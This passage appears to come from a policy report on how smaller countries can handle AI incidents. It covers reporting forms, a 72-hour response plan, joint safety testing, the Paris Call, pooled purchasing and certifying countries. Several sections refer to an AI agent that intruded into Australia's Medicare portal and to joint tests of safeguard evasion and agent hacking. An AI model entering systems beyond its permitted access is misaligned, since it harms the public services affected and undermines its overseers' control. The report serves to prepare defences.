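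Schwab and colleagues point out that every reporting duty they found asks one organisation about its own model or service. Even the EU gets a separate view of each provider. Thresholds make this worse, because ten small incidents may never reach anybody. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied an eight-part set of criteria for escalating incidents to ten real and constructed cases, from cyberattacks to psychological harm, and found design faults that systematically cause authorities to miss incidents. (Two of the paper's authors also worked on the mapping, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

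A common form would make reports easier to combine. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* proposes one with 29 items of information, seven of which a report must include. The European Commission wants its own reporting rules to be compatible with this framework. The framework does not require anyone to fill in the form or send it abroad, and it leaves countries free to decide how they respond to incidents.

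A small country could require hospitals and banks to report minor AI failures on such a form, listing the model, its version and the task, and have one official check the reports each week for repeated failures. Financial regulators already make firms group related failures by cause. Public databases are a weaker substitute. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but it relies heavily on news reports, so it will miss intrusions journalists haven't heard about.

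### The first three days

Suppose a hospital group reports at 8 a.m. that an AI agent seems to be using one of its accounts. The national cyber-security team has 12 people, enough for three shifts of four with no days off.

| Hours since the report | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | **Verify.** Ring the hospital and the suspected developer on numbers already on file, in case the report is a hoax. Copy the logs before anyone restarts a machine. |
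| 1–2 | **Contact the developer.** Send it the times, internet addresses and account names. Ask it to stop the agent, keep its records and list everything else the agent reached. |
| 2–4 | **Warn critical services.** Send hospitals, banks and utilities one page on what to look for and whom to call. |
| 2–6 | **Restrict or isolate.** Disable the stolen accounts and take the affected system off the internet, while the wards work on paper. |
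| 6–24 | **Share information.** Brief ministers, police and the data protection authority, and give other countries' teams the technical signs of the intrusion. |
| 24–72 | **Restore service.** Rebuild from a clean copy with new passwords and keys, start with what patients need most, and watch for the agent's return. |

If the agent is still moving through the network, the first step is to isolate systems. This can also hurt patients, since a hospital without its records may give someone a drug they are allergic to. A doctor who knows which systems the wards can do without should therefore help make the decision.

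Phoning 60 hospitals at ten minutes each would take one person ten hours. The team has too little time for that, so it needs a message list that it has already tested. It should also separate what it has confirmed from what the developer has told it, because early accounts can change, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

### An agent, a weakness and a lost model

The developer can help most when the emergency is a harmful agent whose model runs on the developer's machines, because one call may be enough to end the attack everywhere. With an open-weight model, there may be nobody to call, and the team has to find the computer running the agent. If a cloud company hosts the agent, that company can switch it off.

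A newly disclosed weakness can't simply be switched off. If it is a software flaw, the team has to find out who runs the software, get them to install the fix, and take the most exposed services offline if no fix exists yet. Finding the software can take the longest. In December 2021, organisations around the world spent days searching for Log4j, a small logging component with a serious flaw, because few had a list of the components in their programs.

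Flaws in cryptography are even harder to contain, because disconnecting one server does not help when thousands of systems use the same method. The team should first check the signatures that prove a software update is genuine, since anyone who can forge them can install malicious code on every machine that accepts them. Next come data that must stay secret for decades, such as health records. The December 2026 disclosure did not name the algorithms. After a disclosure like that, the team cannot tell which signatures are weak, so it has to work from its list of the most important systems.

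When a country suddenly loses access to a model, the response team first asks the developer whether the cause is a technical fault or a government order. A hospital can often wait out a fault, which may last an hour. If the cause is an order, services should start moving to their backup model at once, because the order may last for weeks, as it did with Fable 5. If the backup model's supplier cannot serve everyone, the government has to decide which services go first, and should put ambulance dispatch before tax letters.

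Losing a model can also cause a second incident, because staff without their usual tool may paste patient records into a personal account with another chatbot. The first message to hospitals should name the replacement they may use.

### Powers and contacts to arrange beforehand

The team cannot wait for parliament to pass a law at 9 a.m. It needs legal power to:

- demand information from companies and public bodies;
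- order an organisation to disconnect a system;
- share confidential details with other services and governments;
- buy emergency help without a tender.

India's CERT-In can already order a company to hand over information, in close to real time if necessary, or to take protective action. Companies must also keep 180 days of logs in India. That period matters because staff read about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. By then, an agency that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the intrusion to check.

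Governments have often shut down the internet during protests, so a power to disconnect systems needs limits. The law could confine each order to a named system, end it after 72 hours unless a judge extends it, and require the government to publish its reasons afterwards.

New York requires each large developer to name three people who will answer official questions. A smaller country can ask for the same names as a condition of doing business there, which would take the developer almost no effort. It should also ask for a phone number that someone answers at night. The team needs similar numbers for the big cloud companies, the main hospitals, banks and utilities, and its counterparts abroad, and should call them all twice a year to check which have changed.

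Developers also need to know whom to contact, or their warnings may go to an inbox for public tips, as OpenAI's did. A government can publish a single contact point for AI incidents and staff it around the clock.

### Exercises and official plans

The United States has run some of the best-documented exercises. In June 2024 its cyber-security agency, CISA, brought more than 50 experts from companies and from American and foreign agencies to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour simulation of an attack on an AI system. CISA held a second exercise in San Francisco that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook with checklists of what companies should tell the government and one another. The sharing is voluntary. The playbook deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, so it would be less help with an AI agent that attacks somebody else or a model that disappears.

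China added AI safety to its national emergency plan in 2025. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a government-appointed committee, recommend simulation exercises to anticipate future problems, a looser aim than practising a response.

The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 shows what can go wrong in an emergency response. The malicious program spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England before a researcher found a way to stop it. England's health department had a plan, but Britain's National Audit Office found that it had not tested the plan locally. Hospitals were unsure who was in charge and reported the attack to different bodies, including the police. Some lost their e-mail, and staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws the lesson that countries need technical authority,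 trusted information and private channels to companies and other governments.

A small country could practise most of this in an afternoon. It would have to invite a developer, because calling the developer is the step its officials cannot rehearse alone. It should also run the exercise with e-mail switched off.

### Would companies report more without penalties?

India's committee wants a national database of AI incidents to which organisations report voluntarily, in confidence and "without the threat of penalties". It argues that India knows too little about the harm AI does there, and that companies will hide their mistakes if reporting them can lead to a fine. A separate committee on AI in finance also advised tolerance, to encourage early disclosure. Nobody yet knows whether this works, because the database was still a medium-term goal in February 2026, according to a summary from India's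 Press Information Bureau.

Aviation supports the idea for small mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report errors in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents, and airlines must report accidents separately. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels and near-miss reports.

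The evidence favours compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Britain's data protection regulator received about 3,300 reports of breaches in the year before the GDPR made reporting compulsory for most organisations, and about 14,000 in the year after. Some of the 14,000 were trivial, and publicity about the new law probably contributed, but a fourfold rise is hard to explain without the duty to report. Very few of the reports led to a fine.

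A penalty for failing to report an incident deters a company only if someone might find out. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, California's maximum fine of $1 million costs a silent developer $100,000 on average, which is trivial compared with the harm bad publicity could do. Removing the fine would not do much to encourage reporting either, because the company would still fear publicity and lawsuits. Confidentiality is therefore probably the more valuable half of India's offer.

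A country can fine developers for hiding serious incidents, but not for the incidents they report, while also letting companies report near misses in confidence. India is heading that way, since its rule that cyber incidents be reported within six hours already carries punishment. The confidential channel has to let the government warn the hospitals and banks at risk, even if the warning doesn't name the company.

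## What can countries do together that they cannot do alone?

Adopter countries that act together can divide work that each would otherwise repeat, such as testing a model for hacking skills. They can also offer a developer a larger market in return for better terms. They have made some progress on sharing work, but outside the EU they have hardly begun to bargain as a group.

### Common rules in four regions

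The EU can bind AI developers because the European Parliament and a large enough majority of governments can pass a law that applies directly in all 27 countries, even those that voted against it. ASEAN, the association of 11 Southeast Asian countries, works by consensus and has no such power. Its 2024 guide on AI governance and 2025 supplement on generative AI give companies non-binding advice on matters such as how much human oversight a system needs.

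Voluntary guides still help governments that have few specialists. These governments can copy passages into their purchasing contracts, which makes the passages binding on suppliers. The guides also leave members free to go further, as Vietnam did when it passed its own AI law in December 2025.

The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages the 55 members to write national strategies and laws, train people and build computing capacity. The Union needs a treaty to bind its members, and each country must ratify it to be bound, which can take years. The Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but the convention took effect only in June 2023, when the fifteenth country ratified it.

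Latin American and Caribbean ministers signed a declaration on AI ethics in Santiago in 2023 and agreed on a roadmap in Montevideo a year later. The region's most tangible joint result is Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's national AI centre built with partners in other countries. It is far less capable than frontier models, but building it has given local researchers practice and a collection of regional texts.

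| Region | Legal force | Who does the work | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding law | The AI Office, whose model evaluation unit had 36 staff in August 2026 | Formal demands for information from developers, no fines yet |
| ASEAN | Voluntary guides | Working groups of national officials | A shared checklist |
| African Union | Non-binding strategy | Mostly national governments | A common plan, with little sign yet of common rules |
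| Latin America and the Caribbean | Ministerial declarations | National governments, with help from UNESCO and the development bank CAF | A roadmap and a regional model |

Countries without a regional legislature can also create a common rule by writing the same text into their own laws. A developer is more likely to stay in several small markets if their rules match. The AI bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria were all still in committee in July 2026, so their drafters could have agreed on one form for reporting incidents and one set of deadlines with almost no extra work.

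### Testing the same models together

Ten governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and now concentrates on the science of testing, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

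Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran three joint exercises in the first year. In the November 2024 pilot, they used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot software to test Meta's Llama 3.1 on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. The network did not give a verdict on the model, but reported lessons about testing methods, including how differences in the testers' approaches affected the results.

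The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris in February 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Both people and a language model graded the answers. How well the safeguards worked varied by language and type of harm, and the automated grader was less reliable in some languages than in others.

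Given that last finding, a small institute that wants to save money by using a model for grading should first have fluent speakers check a sample.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The aim was again to improve the tests themselves.

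Testers need to agree on method because the same agent can get very different scores under different rules. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. An institute that allows ten independent attempts will report the chance of at least one success, which is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who reads the two reports will think the institutes tested very different agents.

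In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Common methods like these let one country use another's results, but a hospital in Lima cannot learn from the joint exercises whether a new model is safe to buy.

The members could get more out of the network by dividing the work. If a thorough hacking evaluation takes five specialists a month, nine institutes that each test the same model use 45 months of specialists' time to answer one question. If each institute tested for a different danger, they could cover nine with about the same effort. They would have to trust one another's results, and some would be reluctant to share the most sensitive ones. At least two institutes should test for each of the worst dangers, such as help with making biological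 weapons, in case one is short of staff.

### What the Paris Call promises

Governments and companies have also promised to share warnings. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. All nine are adopter countries. The heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

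For a small country, the signatories' most useful promise is probably to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. An institute in Freetown could then read the same results as one in London.

Developers also promised to build in ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". The promise covers unreleased models, such as the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, but not open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

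The section on warnings is much weaker. The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call doesn't name anyone to receive a warning, define a serious incident, or set a deadline or penalty. OpenAI could therefore have waited 83 days to tell Australia without breaching the Call. The Call also requires support for independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power.

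At a summit in Manila on 17 November, Japan and ASEAN adopted a joint statement on economic resilience and launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). The partners will look for ways to address new weaknesses created by advances in AI, but reports of the launch mention no budget, staff or deadlines. Singapore is the only ASEAN country among the International Network's founders, so Japan could usefully share the network's methods with the other ten members.

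Countries have sometimes got information from an AI developer by asking through an international body they already belong to. Chatham House reports that in mid-May 2026 Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, apparently about its Mythos model. The board's members include authorities from Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, whose central banks might have waited longer for a meeting if each had asked alone.

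### Buying together

No group of countries appears to have bought access to a frontier model together. The nearest case in AI is the EU's joint purchasing of supercomputers. The EU paid half the cost of LUMI, a machine in Finland, and a group of countries led by Finland paid the rest in return for shares of its computing time. A country such as Estonia could not have bought a machine of that size alone. But LUMI runs on American processors, and its owners still need models to run on it.

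Vaccines are a better precedent for buying a product that only a few foreign companies make. Since the late 1970s, the Pan American Health Organization has run a fund that buys vaccines for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Each country forecasts how much it needs. The fund combines the orders and negotiates one price with the manufacturers, so a small island pays the same per dose as Brazil. Countries can also pay after delivery, which helps those with little cash.

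An AI fund could work in a similar way. Ten governments with 100,000 users each would bring a million users to the negotiation, more than three times as many as the Netherlands had when it got Microsoft to change its privacy terms. At $25 a month per user, they would spend $300 million a year. They could agree on one set of clauses covering incidents, model changes and audits, and appoint one team to negotiate them. Each government could then place its own orders. Countries that could not afford specialist lawyers would get the same contract as the others.

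Joint buying can also expose all the participating countries to the same supply failure. COVAX, the international scheme to supply Covid-19 vaccines, relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When India was short of vaccines in the spring of 2021, it held back exports for months. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year, but it reached its first billion only in January 2022. The American order on Fable 5 had a similar effect on foreign customers, though for a much shorter time. An AI fund should therefore sign with at least two developers from different countries and require each government to test its backup.

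COVAX also had less money and a later place in the queue because rich countries had already made their own deals with manufacturers. This problem would probably recur with frontier AI, since Germany or Japan might make their own deals for scarce access to a model.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A joint purchase affects only what governments buy. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed that countries use access to their whole markets as leverage. An International AI Organization would examine how well each country oversees AI and certify the countries that meet a common standard. Members would then refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries.

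A national regulator, not the organisation, would inspect the leading developers, which should reassure governments that worry about exposing their companies' secrets. To be certified, a country might have to license the training of large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. For large models, the proposal gives an example threshold of 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU now presumes systemic risk.

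Suppose Kenya and India are certified and the United States is not. A Kenyan hospital wants to buy a tool for reading X-rays from an Indian company, which built it on Claude.

1. The Indian company declares which model the tool contains and where the developer trained it.
2. Kenya's health regulator looks up both countries on the organisation's list. India is on it, but the United States is missing.
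3. The regulator refuses the import, even if the tool passed every medical test, because no certified country oversaw the training of Claude.
4. The Indian company can rebuild the tool on a model from a certified country, or wait for the United States to qualify.

Kenya does not have to inspect Anthropic. It also can't easily make an exception to the import rule, because the organisation could require members to enforce the rule to keep their own certificates. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions. Normally each country hopes that another will take on the burden of enforcing them, but here a country enforces the rule by doing nothing.

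Membership would be fairly easy for most adopter countries, since they have no frontier developers to license. The organisation could, on request, monitor companies in countries that lack inspectors, leaving any penalties to the national government.

Similar arrangements exist in shipping, aviation and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of doing business there. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result.

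#### If the United States or China refuses

The Financial Action Task Force began with the G7, so it included the countries with the largest financial centres from the start. An AI organisation without the United States and China would be far weaker. If its members enforced the rule strictly, the hospital in the Kenyan example would lose the X-ray tool and almost every alternative built on a frontier model. The members would be cutting off their own access to frontier AI, which is what they feared Washington might do.

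Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading AI countries would soon introduce licensing or something similar. Neither the US federal government nor any state has done so. China already requires many chatbots to pass a security assessment before companies can offer them to the public, so on paper it might come closer to earning a certificate, although much of that assessment concerns political content. American allies would find it very hard to join a system that admitted China and excluded the United States.

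The members could start with a few products that have good alternatives, and give everyone several years' notice. They would also need to limit the rule to products that contain a model. The proposal covers goods "whose supply chains embody AI", which could include a car whose engineers used ChatGPT, and customs officers could not check whether they had. The rule would also be hard to enforce for open-weight models, because downloads do not pass through customs.

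Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start such a regime and trade could then bring in the rest. This is plausible if the EU, Japan, India and Brazil are among the first members, but much less plausible for a group of small countries, because a developer could do without their combined market.

#### Would trade law allow it?

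Trager and colleagues think such restrictions are, on their face, compatible with world trade law. Governments may restrict trade to protect life, health or their essential security, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism.

The closest precedent is a trade dispute over shrimp. In 1996 the United States barred wild shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. Its appeal judges ruled in 1998 that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, but that the United States had discriminated because it had in effect demanded that other countries copy its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. In 2001 the judges accepted a revised rule that allowed different methods if they worked about as well.

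An AI organisation could follow that example by judging a country's oversight on how well it works, whatever form it takes, and by offering the United States and China talks on the same terms as every other country. Its members would also be less exposed to trade challenges if they based their safety requirements on an international testing standard. For goods, trade rules presume that such requirements are not unnecessary barriers.

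Even a strong legal case might not protect the members. The World Trade Organization has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs without waiting for a ruling, as it has threatened to do over digital taxes.

### Does cooperation need a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in a Chatham House research paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only after a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious.

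Countries can agree to warn each other of accidents, as they did after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Sweden detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them. It took effect a month later. Unlike the Paris Call, the convention specifies who must warn whom.

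But the drafters built on existing guidelines for reporting such accidents, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in January 1985. A crisis also does not guarantee a quick agreement. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic treaty only in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 began, and postponed the rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines.

The events of 2026 fit this mixed record. The Medicare breach led Australia to plan its own law, and the Paris Call followed a summer of similar incidents, but neither produced a binding agreement between countries, perhaps because the harm was too small. Some cooperation also began without a disaster, since the International Network started its joint tests long before an agent broke into a government website.

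A sensible government would therefore draft the text of an agreement now and expect to sign it later. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War "red phones", links between experts, and better information sharing between companies and governments. They also want governments to avoid blaming the wrong party. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computer systems, Chinese officials might well have taken it for American espionage, and a phone call could have prevented a dangerous response.

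In a June 2026 article, Chatham House says middle powers can either align with one superpower or coordinate among themselves. It warns that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The United States issued its order on Fable 5 nine days later.

Chatham House wants countries to strengthen the International Network so that it can share information about threats and support cross-border response teams. It suggests Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom as hosts for emergency back-channels. It also thinks a bloc could bargain with developers over two shared interests, keeping customers' trust and avoiding system-wide disruption. Such bargaining should work for warnings and access to defensive tools, but it is less likely to work when safety would delay a profitable release.

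However, the network's members built it for technical work, and they include the United States. A government that wants to discuss the next American cut-off would need another forum.

### Who writes the rules, and how long it takes

Most countries have little part in these efforts. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Kenya is the only African founder of the International Network, which has no Latin American founders. Sierra Leone is the only low-income country whose leader signed the Paris Call.

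Countries that take part in joint testing can influence what the tests cover. The network tested safeguards in Kiswahili, presumably because Kenya took part, but not in Amharic or Quechua. A country that joins later can adopt the finished method, but others will already have chosen which languages and dangers to study.

Companies often get involved early in the drafting. In 2023 Reuters reported that ASEAN officials had sent a draft of their guide to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The certification proposal had 12 authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft. Companies know things that the drafters need, and their involvement doesn't make a text wrong, but a health ministry in Laos or Malawi should see the draft when the companies do.

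Agreements usually take longer to reach when more countries are included, and delay is a serious problem when developers release new models every few months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of their proposed AI organisation within six months of a summit, noting that 52 governments had negotiated the basic treaty on civil aviation in about a month in 1944. More than three years after the proposal, nobody has set up the AI organisation.

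A small group can move faster if it publishes its drafts, pays for poorer countries' experts to attend and lets others join later on the same terms. Such a group suits detailed technical work, but more countries need to take part in deciding which harms matter most. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The African Union joined the G20 in 2023, so it can ask for changes before the standards are final if its members have agreed on what to ask for.
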